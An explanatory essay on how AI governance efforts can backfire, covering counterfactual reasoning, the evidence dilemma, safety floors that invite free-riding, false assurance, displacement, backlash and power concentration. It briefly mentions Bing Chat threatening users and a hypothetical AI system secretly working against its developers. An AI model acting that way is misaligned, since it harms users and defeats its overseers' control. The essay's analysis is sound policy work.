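# Recognising when AI governance efforts do damage, and changing course under incomplete information

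## What it means for AI governance to do damage

AI governance is the attempt to influence how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it, through means ranging from binding law to private promises and public campaigns. People who take part usually have to act before they can know what their actions will do, and they learn little about the effects afterwards. An action can therefore do harm for years while they believe it is working. The tools for recognising such cases and changing course on incomplete information come mostly from decision theory, statistics and the evaluation of public programmes.

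A governance action, in what follows, is a law, rule, standard, voluntary commitment, grant or campaign whose purpose is to change how people build or use AI. Several kinds of actor take such actions:

- Legislators pass statutes. In June 2026 two members of the US House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, put their names to a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
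- Regulators write detailed rules under those statutes and enforce them. US officials police the sale of advanced chips to China, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe criticism from both parties of how they do it.
- Companies make commitments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
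- Funders pay for research and advocacy. Some foundations use consultancies for this: Lau and Frame work at one, Freedman Consulting, which advises foundations and nonprofits on technology policy.
- Advocates campaign. In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, sixteen Nobel laureates among them, issued the statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which urges governments and companies to prepare for an economic upheaval.

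### Damage compared with what

An action does damage when it leaves something that people value worse off than it would have been without the action. The effect of the action is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is the outcome with the action and *Y*₀ is the outcome without it, called the counterfactual. Nobody observes both outcomes, and a before-and-after comparison uses the earlier situation in place of *Y*₀. This is misleading whenever things were changing anyway, as they are in AI.

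Public claims of damage often skip the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall, argues that US controls on technology sales to China have backfired "massively" because China went on to develop its own capabilities and sell them abroad. That may be true, but the sequence of events does not establish it. The controls backfired only if Chinese industry is now stronger than it would have been if it had kept buying American products, and a government that wanted its own chip industry might have built one anyway.

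### Four verdicts on one law

Suppose a parliament passes a Testing Act that requires developers to pay an independent laboratory to test each large model for dangerous abilities before release. Its stated goal is to reduce serious incidents involving such models. Real proposals come close to this. The Associated Press quotes a policy director at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all developers of the most advanced models.

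There were 30 incidents in the year before the Act. Use of the models is growing, so without the Act there would be 40 in the following year. Testing costs the industry $200 million a year, and parliament values each avoided incident at $30 million. All these numbers are invented, and a real parliament could never observe the 40.

| Verdict | Incidents without the Act | Incidents with the Act | Other consequences |
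|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 40 | 40 | $200 million spent |
| Costly but worthwhile | 40 | 32 | $200 million spent, $240 million of harm avoided |
| Harmful to a bystander goal | 40 | 32 | As above, but 35 small developers survive instead of 50 |
| Backfiring on its own goal | 40 | 46 | $200 million spent, $180 million of harm added |

The Act is ineffective if the laboratories find only what the developers would have found themselves, because it then wastes money without making anyone less safe. If the Act is worthwhile, companies still complain about costs they can document to the dollar, while nobody can observe the eight incidents it prevented. Complaints about cost are therefore weak evidence of damage.

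A bystander goal is something people value that the action did not set out to promote. Here that goal is competition, which suffers because fifteen small firms cannot afford the tests and close. This verdict and the previous one can both be true. The Act yields a surplus of $40 million a year, so it is still worth having if the country values those firms at less than that, and is a net loss if it values them at more. Even then the Act would not have backfired, because an action backfires only when the outcome is worse for its own goal than the counterfactual. That would happen if, for instance, customers took a passed test as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions.

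In all four cases, incidents rise after the Act, from 30 to 32, 40 or 46. A newspaper that compared the two years would report that all four laws had failed, but it would be wrong about two of them, judged by the goal parliament had set.

### Whose goals, and by when

Changing one line of the Act can change how a harm is classified. If the preamble names a competitive domestic industry as a second goal, the loss of fifteen firms counts as a backfire rather than harm to a bystander. When drafters state few goals, or vague ones, fewer harms count as backfires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, calls for a clear statement of the desired outcomes when legislators decide which companies a rule should cover. Such a statement also helps anyone who later has to judge the rule.

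People can also disagree about who counts as harmed. In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar lists privacy, autonomy, equality and safety among the interests that AI can threaten. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives economic growth as its reason for removing "red tape". A rule that delays a product by six months to check it for discrimination would be a success by the scholar's criteria but a setback by the administration's. More data on the length of the delay would not settle this disagreement, which is about which interests should count.

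The timing of a review matters as much. Suppose the testing laboratories prevent no incidents in their first two years, while they learn the work, and eight a year after that. The Act is $400 million down after two years and gains $40 million in each later year, so it breaks even at the end of year twelve. A review in year five would correctly find a loss of $280 million, and a review in year twenty would correctly find a gain of $320 million. Export controls could have the opposite pattern, with an early benefit while a rival is short of chips and a later loss as its manufacturers grow stronger.

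Opposing regulation can also have different effects in the short and long term. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, from the newsletter fasterplease, summarises an argument by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, that public hostility to AI makes regulation inevitable and that delay will only produce worse rules later. If he is right, a campaign to keep AI free of bad rules can lead to worse ones by blocking a moderate bill today.

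### Sign uncertainty and the choice to do nothing

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action's total effect is good or bad, not just how large it is. An analyst who is sure the Testing Act would prevent between 8 and 20 incidents a year is uncertain only about the size of the effect. The net benefit lies between $40 million and $400 million, so the Act is worth passing even at the low end.

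Another analyst gives the Act a 60 per cent chance of preventing eight incidents, a 25 per cent chance of changing nothing and a 15 per cent chance of adding six. In millions of dollars, its expected value is

0.60 × 40 − 0.25 × 200 − 0.15 × 380 = −83.

By this analyst's own estimates, the Act's benefits will probably exceed its costs, but it is still a bad bet. Under sign uncertainty, when we don't know whether a policy helps or harms, doubling its budget or making it stricter may double the damage. In AI policy, the uncertainty often begins with which risks to target. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology governance professors Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early railway age worried about passengers suffocating at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

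Being unsure whether a measure would do good or harm is not enough reason to leave things alone, because doing nothing also has consequences, and these can be just as uncertain. In the example, incidents rise from 30 to 40 if parliament does nothing. Other people also keep acting in the meantime. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for clarity about AI to letting pollution continue unchecked before cleaning it up. They also point to an executive order by Trump that seeks to override state AI laws, which makes holding back from rules in the United States a policy that somebody has to enforce.

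Using inaction as the baseline for measuring a policy's effects does not imply that inaction is harmless. If the Act leaves a country $40 million better off than inaction would, the Act is better by $40 million whichever of the two is the baseline. People who believe that causing harm is morally worse than allowing it can weight the two differently, but they still need to estimate both.

### The evidence dilemma

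The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" at the centre of AI policy. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

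An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned only that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", not "harmful". That wording set the risk of wasted effort from acting against the risk of serious harm from waiting, which favours acting. The 2026 wording allows for sign uncertainty on both sides.

The dilemma is more acute for some topics than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future abilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that framing the choice as one between wrong-headed rules and dangerous inaction assumes a government gets only one attempt, when it can amend its rules as it learns. They concede that in practice rules tend to persist even after the evidence has turned against them, which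 leaves much of the dilemma in place.

### How much evidence before a rule?

One answer to the dilemma is to let rules follow observed effects. Mani Basharzad, a researcher at the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, argues in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) that every prediction in the "We Must Act Now" statement hangs on the word "could", and that employment and productivity figures do not yet show the upheaval. Until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, he would have governments do nothing, because rules written for imagined harms risk stifling innovation and shielding established firms from newcomers. (He presents the statement as a demand for guardrails. The wording in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) also asks economists and policymakers "to understand the economics of transformative AI".)

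Others hold a milder version of this view. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado opposes departing from existing law until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani, proposed in 2024 that "highly committal" policy in particular should require strong evidence. The railway example illustrates the concern they share, that regulators who act on a guess may guard against the wrong danger, such as suffocation, and neglect a real one, such as the boilers.

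Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* to answer them. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but object to requiring so much of it that rules which would produce evidence are blocked. They also use history to argue that such demands can delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They print both passages without names beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and ask the reader to guess which is which.

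They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure. A good record can also precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was lost.

They therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. They write that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen evidence-seeking aims, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that such duties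 are a burden by arguing that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. They also address the fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later, arguing that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers.

The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not whether any particular demand today is one. The examples also come from debates in which the warnings proved right. Basharzad gives his own examples, such as the economist David Ricardo's warning during the Industrial Revolution that machinery could be "very injurious" to workers. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco and oil cases, but say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

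*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. The researchers see a conflict between these findings and industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delaying tactic. The counts are better evidence of the conflict than of a delaying tactic, because the data contain no evidence of motive. Even as evidence of a conflict they are limited, since citations are a poor measure of an argument's quality and trade associations that speak for the same firms cited 1.7 times as much as the firms themselves.

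Casper and colleagues' claim that the downside of a registration duty is "practically negligible" is weaker, because it is also a forecast. The invented Testing Act is a process rule, similar to the independent risk assessments on their list, and any of the four verdicts could apply to it. Basharzad's opposite warning, that early rules would stifle innovation, is also based on what could happen.

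The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani argued in 2024 for a high bar of evidence, but a year later was a lead writer of the California report, which counts prediction and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. The report also recommends incident reporting and whistleblower protection, as Casper and colleagues do. The remaining disagreement is with those who would impose no new duties until harm is visible. They fear that each duty makes it more expensive for small firms to enter the market. Casper and colleagues reply that without duties to document and report, much of the harm will never become visible.

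## How governance efforts make things worse

### How often laws miss their aim

When the US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, almost everyone took it for a statement of principle. Neither Congress nor the major newspapers paid attention to a late addition that required environmental impact statements. Builders now spend years on studies of more than a thousand pages, and opponents can delay a project by suing over gaps in the study. Brian Potter tells this story in *How Predictable Are Laws?* (Construction Physics, 2026) and tries to measure how common such surprises are.

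Potter randomly selected five federal laws of at least ten pages from each year between 1976 and 2023. For each one, he had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, work out from documents of the time what people expected the law to do, research what it did, and score the difference on a scale from −10 to +10, with negative scores for laws that did less than expected and positive scores for those that did more. Of the 239 laws with enough information to score, 95 scored between −1 and 1, and 117 scored between 2 and 4 in either direction. About 11 per cent diverged substantially, scoring 5 or more in either direction.

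The scale measures how surprising a law's effects were, so that 11 per cent is not a rate of harm. One of Potter's examples of a law that overshot is the 1978 tax act that led to the 401(k), which tens of millions of Americans now use to save for retirement. His scale puts laws that had the opposite of their intended effects at the same positive end as welcome surprises. A law can also do exactly what its drafters predicted and still harm a goal it wasn't aimed at, so the share of harmful laws could be higher or lower than 11 per cent. Potter calls the results preliminary because he kept finding effects that the AI had missed. The most recent laws have also had little time to produce unexpected effects.

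If a few harmful laws did most of the damage, even an accurate count of harmful laws would be a poor measure of the total. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea raise this possibility for altruistic projects in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020). Effective altruists, who look for the most efficient ways of doing good, often argue that the best projects achieve orders of magnitude more than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea answer that the reasons for expecting a few enormous successes can also be reasons for expecting a few enormous failures, so the distribution of outcomes may have a heavy tail on both sides. Suppose that 90 out of 100 projects each do one unit of good, nine each do one unit of harm, and one does 200 units of harm. Together, the projects do 119 units of net harm, even though most of them help. This argument is about what to expect and does not measure the harm such projects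 have done, but it is a reason to consider how a project could fail badly as well as how often projects fail.

AI governance efforts can make things worse in several ways. Researchers have modelled one of these in mathematical detail, showing how companies can offset the effect of a rule. Most of the others come from people in AI safety listing ways their own field could do damage, and are supported more by argument than by measurement.

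### Companies offset the rule

When the law makes one company do more about safety, another company in the same supply chain may do less. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to show how total safety can fall as a result. In the game, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it to one field, such as summarising doctors' notes. The developer invests in safety first, knowing how the specialist will respond. The specialist can add to that safety but cannot reduce it, and the two share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

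In the simplest version, each player gets half the revenue, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and effort costs its own square. If the developer puts in effort *g* and the specialist puts in *s*, total safety is *g* + *s* and the payoffs from safety are:

- developer: ½(*g* + *s*) − *g*²
- specialist: ½(*g* + *s*) − *s*²

Both also invest in performance, which in this version has no bearing on the result.

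Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each invest in safety until investing more would cost them more than the extra revenue they would receive. Both reach that point at 0.25, so total safety is 0.50. Suppose a regulator then forbids the specialist to sell any product with a safety level below 0.40. The existing product already exceeds this minimum, but the developer now stops investing because the specialist will have to reach 0.40 alone. The developer then receives 0.20 at no cost, compared with a payoff of 0.1875 before the rule. The specialist would have chosen to invest only 0.25, so it does no more than the rule requires, and total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

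The table repeats the calculation for other floors, using the parameter values from the paper's basic example. The numbers are illustrative, and their units do not correspond to anything in the real industry.

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Total safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
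| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires only if the floor lies between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the developer would earn too little from a minimally safe product to make free-riding worthwhile. Above it, the floor raises total safety above the unregulated level. At a floor of 0.60, the specialist loses money on safety but stays in business because it still earns 0.19 from performance. In the last row, each company can afford to invest more because the law guarantees that the other will too. Both earn more than they would without a rule, and total safety doubles.

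Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one floor backfires in each game with quadratic costs where the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. They call this an existence result, meaning that it shows such harm can happen but not how often. When they let the companies negotiate their revenue shares before investing, only a few floors backfired, and the loss of safety was modest. In their model, no floor backfires if it applies only to the developer.

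They also offer comparisons from outside AI. In the 1990s a US court held the internet provider Prodigy liable for what its users posted because it moderated their posts, while another court cleared CompuServe, which moderated nothing. Congress worried that providers would stop moderating, so it passed Section 230, a law protecting them from such liability. The law shows that Congress took this incentive seriously, but it was responding to a worry rather than a measured decline in moderation. In another of their examples, Amazon denies liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors and argues that the contractor is responsible. Large companies evidently do try to leave safety duties to smaller ones, but the example doesn't show whether the roads became more dangerous as a result.

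### A model in which the same rule does no harm

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that lose money when its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider invests in safety training and then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency can then add its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

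In this model, a floor for the agencies has no effect if it is at or below the level they would choose anyway. A higher floor raises total safety, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Very strict rules can still do damage by reducing profits so far that agencies stop using the chatbot.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's stylised quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Comparing the equations points to two assumptions in particular.

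One difference between the models is how downstream companies respond to their supplier. In the earlier model, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety the developer provides, so more effort by the developer always makes the product safer. Once there is a safety floor, the specialist has to fill any gap below it, so the developer can leave some of the work to the specialist. Tsoy's agencies fill gaps even without a law. Each has a target level of safety *K*, based on the losses it would suffer from accidents. If the provider contributes *p*, the agency adds *K* − *p*, or nothing if *p* is already larger than *K*. A floor below *K* therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to others.

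The other assumption is about how the supplier gets paid. In the earlier model, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested. If the provider leaves the agencies more work, they gain less from the chatbot and will pay less for it.

The fee alone can remove the backfire. Suppose that in the worked example the specialist keeps all the revenue but pays the developer half of what it gains from safety after its own costs, and that they agree on this deal after the developer has invested. Without a rule, the developer would invest 0.25 and the specialist 0.50, for a total of 0.75. If the regulator set a floor of 0.70 and the developer stopped investing, the developer would save 0.0625, but its fee would drop from 0.25 to 0.105 because the specialist would have to do all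 the work. The developer therefore keeps investing, and total safety stays at 0.75.

Whether a weak rule backfires may depend on the contracts between AI developers and their customers. A developer that negotiates with a few large customers probably loses income if it leaves more safety work to them, while one that sells access to thousands of small firms at a fixed price may not. Both papers are theoretical. Tsoy's also assumes identical downstream firms and perfect enforcement, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. In both papers, a duty on the developer alone does not lower total safety.

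In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that covers only downstream companies to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He suggests asking whom any proposed rule targets and how the other companies will respond. The EU AI Act places duties on both upstream and downstream companies, though this does not ensure that each duty is strong enough.

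### False assurance

A safety measure can also do damage by creating false assurance, which is confidence that a risk is under control when it isn't. This becomes dangerous when it leads people to drop other precautions. In the invented Testing Act, the tests alone would cut incidents from 40 a year to 32. If customers then stopped doing their own checks on the models, and this raised incidents by a quarter, the number would be back at 40. With any larger increase, the Act would cause more incidents than it prevented.

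Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes the same danger in technical research in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His example is a method for detecting whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. If the method works only partly, people may believe they have solved the problem and move on. Enthusiasm for it may also lead them to neglect a different approach that would have worked. A forum post, *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, adds "safety-washing", in which misleading or barely useful research makes AI look safer than it is.

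These stories are plausible, but Karnofsky presents his as something that might happen, and the forum post lists the danger without a documented case. Estimating the damage would require knowing which precautions people took before the measure and which they dropped because of it. A company that adds an external audit and keeps all its internal checks loses only the cost of the audit, even if the audit is poor.

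Well-founded confidence can also have unwelcome effects. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, mentions a proposal from people at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In it, China and the United States hold back from a military AI race because each fears the other has sabotaged its systems. On that view, good protection against sabotage would remove a reason for caution. Karnofsky replies that governments might race anyway, assuming their rivals would take the same gamble.

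### Activity moves elsewhere

If a rule applies in only one place, companies or their customers can move elsewhere. If they are just as dangerous there, the move merely cancels the rule's benefit. The rule backfires only if moving makes them more dangerous, for instance because nobody supervises them in the new place.

Suppose that ten developers each cause four incidents a year, 40 in all, and that a rule reduces this to three each for those who stay in the country. Developers who leave are unsupervised and cause six each. If three leave, the world has 39 incidents a year. If four leave, it has 42, but a government that counts only domestic incidents would record a drop from 40 to 18 and conclude that the rule was very successful.

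Recent events in the United States look like displacement, though this is uncertain. In June 2026 the government required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Some weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and it subsequently published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run it themselves. Laufer describes these events together in Fast Company but does not say that one caused the other. Moonshot may have planned the release long before the restriction, and only data on what Anthropic's customers did next could show how many switched. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues more generally that export controls cannot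 stop advanced AI from spreading.

Displacement can also happen between companies in the same country. Karnofsky imagines ten companies with equally capable models, where only a few of the companies are perfectly protected against theft. A foreign state that wanted a model would steal it from one of the others, so the world gains almost nothing until all ten are secure. With sabotage, each company that protects itself does some good, because if attackers corrupt the models of seven companies, people can still use those of the other three. Security spending can therefore be wasted when the attacker can get what it wants elsewhere.

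He applies similar reasoning to slowing down. If Anthropic left the race, he argues, its competitors would welcome the news and find it easier to recruit. Others cite this as a reason not to impose restraints that only the more careful companies will accept. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves this danger out, partly because Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution, has since taken the lead. That is some evidence against a strong version of the worry, though without its precautions Anthropic might have been further ahead or further behind.

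### Backlash and polarisation

A campaign can create its own opposition by tying an issue to one political side, so that the other side opposes measures it might once have accepted. The damage then shows up in later decisions, such as the defeat of a bill unrelated to the campaign.

Karnofsky thinks AI is unusually prone to backlash. Almost everyone who works in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, he says, but whatever someone wants to do about AI, there is a coalition that wants the opposite. On a much smaller scale, he has heard many stories of people who did good safety work but annoyed somebody important. This evidence is anecdotal, and people are likely to remember such stories better than the meetings that went well.

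The push in Washington to override state AI laws might be an example of backlash. Each strict state law gives companies another reason to ask Congress for a single national rule, and the draft bill of June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years. If strict state laws led to that bill, their supporters may end up with less regulation than if they had sought milder laws. But companies that operate nationwide would prefer one set of rules anyway, and might have asked for an override even if the state laws had been mild. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how members of Congress would have voted without the state laws.

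Opponents of regulation also risk a backlash. Anton Leicht argues that resisting moderate bills will lead to worse ones later, as a public already hostile to AI reacts against that resistance.

### Concentrated and dispersed power

Rules that are expensive to follow tend to leave fewer companies in the market, which people who worry about AI sometimes see as an advantage. In a November 2025 interview excerpted in the forum compilation *Quotes*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that two leading companies can agree to avoid a dangerous race more easily than ten can, and are easier for a regulator to supervise. But she then asks what happens if this works and a very small number of people control an extremely powerful technology. She says such concentrations of power have historically been very bad for everyone else.

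AI could make the concentration of power worse than in the past. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how AI systems that replace human workers would take away much of the economic and political power people have because others need their labour. The few people who controlled those systems could then make important decisions without effective oversight. Spreading the technology widely guards against this, but it also gives access to people who would misuse it and makes it harder to stop any one developer from losing control of a dangerous system.

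People can agree on every detail of how a governance scheme works and still disagree about whether it does harm, because they disagree about how likely the dangers are. Wiblin says in the interview with Toner that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. Suppose a strict licensing scheme halves this risk but adds two percentage points to the chance that a small group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the initial risk at 1 in 2 would expect the scheme to remove 25 percentage points of risk and add two, making the world much safer. Someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would expect the scheme to remove only 0.05 points and add two, making the world much more dangerous. The scheme reduces the total risk only if the initial risk is above 4 per cent.

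In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky argues more generally that almost anything that touches AI policy makes power more or less centralised, and so has a nearly 50 per cent chance of doing harm. He includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because its results affect what governments decide. Wiblin thinks the odds of helping are nearer 60 to 40 for some projects, at least over the next few decades. Karnofsky accepts that such odds are more reasonable for goals of limited scope, but not for attempts to improve the whole future of humanity.

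Karnofsky makes a stronger case that governance efforts can do harm than that harm is almost as likely as benefit. A policy that prevents many accidents and shifts power very slightly also moves along his spectrum, but the shift may be far too small to outweigh the accidents prevented. His conclusion holds for actions whose effects on power are large compared with their other effects. Compulsory licences for all developers may fit that description, but a requirement to report accidents probably doesn't.

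### A weak rule blocks a better one

People who favour strict regulation often have to decide whether to support a weaker bill that has a chance of passing. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) until someone can prove it safe. Such a ban needs a great deal of political support, so he asks how much light-touch rules would reduce the risk in the meantime, and considers their downsides.

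A weak law does damage if a stronger one would otherwise have followed. Once it passes, legislators may feel that they have dealt with the subject, and voters may lose interest. Companies that have paid to comply with the first law will resist a second. A weak law can also block stricter ones directly. If Congress overrode state AI laws with a weak national standard, states could not adopt stricter rules.

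California's Proposition 22 shows how governance efforts can make things worse. The measure, which voters passed in 2020, guaranteed ride-hailing and delivery drivers a minimum wage during rides and some help with health costs, but classified them as contractors rather than employees. Laufer and colleagues report that one study estimated drivers could still earn well below the state's minimum wage after accounting for waiting time and expenses. The companies spent record amounts campaigning for the measure, evidently because they preferred giving drivers modest benefits to giving them the stronger protections that come with employment.

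This is better evidence than a hypothetical, but it is a single case, and the companies wrote much of what they wanted into the law itself. Other weak laws can make stronger ones easier to develop. An agency that collects accident reports gains staff, experience and a record of what goes wrong, which is why Casper and colleagues favour early requirements to gather information. The disagreement is about how a first law affects demand for a second. A law is less likely to block a better one if it leaves the subject open and produces new evidence than if it declares the subject settled or forbids other authorities to act.

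### Safety work that speeds up AI

Work to make AI safer can also make it more capable or lead companies to release it sooner. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes that people have raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it a better product. Critics now raise similar concerns about tests of dangerous abilities and about interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Funding, training programmes and publicity can have the same effect if they draw talented people into AI who then work on making it more powerful.

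The post's most concrete evidence is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. This does not show that AI is more advanced today than it would have been without the safety movement, since other companies might have hired the same researchers and built the same systems. But there is more historical evidence for this way of making things worse than for most of the others, because people who set out to reduce the risk from AI helped found companies that build it.

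Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues in an essay that *Quotes* also excerpts that solving some safety problems may do no good, or even do harm, if more obscure problems are what would cause a catastrophe. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and will hesitate to release an AI system until someone has solved it. Leaders may release a system without noticing the obscure problems. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner and leaves less time for work on the obscure ones.

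Dai's argument depends on leaders delaying release while a legible problem is unsolved. Karnofsky describes an industry in which many don't, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If he is right, leaving the problem unsolved delays release very little. When a company is going to release its system anyway, it is better for the problem to be fixed first. Karnofsky also uses this view of the industry to defend working at an AI company. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away, and he thinks the loss of their influence would do more harm than the delay would do good.

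He has an interest in that conclusion, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president and co-founder. His argument also rests on a prediction about how other companies would respond, and few companies have left the race, so there is little evidence to test it. The forum post puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60 per cent, with very little confidence in that number.

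## Why feedback is sparse and late

Estimates like that 60 per cent remain guesses partly because the results of governance efforts take years to appear. Before a law can change how often AI harms anyone, legislators must propose and adopt it, its duties must begin to apply, and companies must comply in ways that change how they build or sell their systems. Someone then has to measure whether the number of accidents or crimes has changed.

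### Dates for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the early stages can take. The EU postponed the Act's dates for high-risk systems in July 2026, and the table uses the new dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the postponement.

| Stage | Date in the AI Act | Months after proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | 0 |
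| Adoption | In force August 2024 | 40 |
| Application | General-purpose models: August 2025 | 52 |
| | High-risk systems: December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 |
| Compliance | Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models from August 2026 | 64 |
| Changed behaviour | No fixed date | |
| Changed outcomes | No fixed date | |
| Measurement | No fixed date | |

General-purpose models are those people can adapt to many uses, such as the models behind chatbots. The high-risk duties apply first to AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and later to AI inside products that already need safety approval. In October 2026, five and a half years after the proposal, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for two months and the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

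The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations, so nobody could have started collecting evidence about them when the Act was proposed.

Some companies design next year's product around a law they expect, while others fill in the forms once it applies and change nothing else. Costs therefore tend to appear before benefits, as they did in the year-five review of the invented Testing Act. Harm from false assurance can also be slow to appear, because a company that drops its own safety checks may go years without an accident.

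For the Testing Act, the whole sequence might take five years. Parliament needs a year to pass the bill and gives companies another year to prepare. The laboratories take six months to work through the first models, and tested models take a year to replace the older ones. Officials then count incidents for a year and publish the figures six months later. If parliament then amends the Act, and each round of amendment also takes five years, an official with a thirty-year career will see six rounds of evidence.

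### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimates that this length, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, doubles every 4.2 months. Two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. At one doubling every four months, that is six doublings, so the Commission would now be supervising systems that can handle tasks 64 times as long as the tasks systems could handle when the Act became law.

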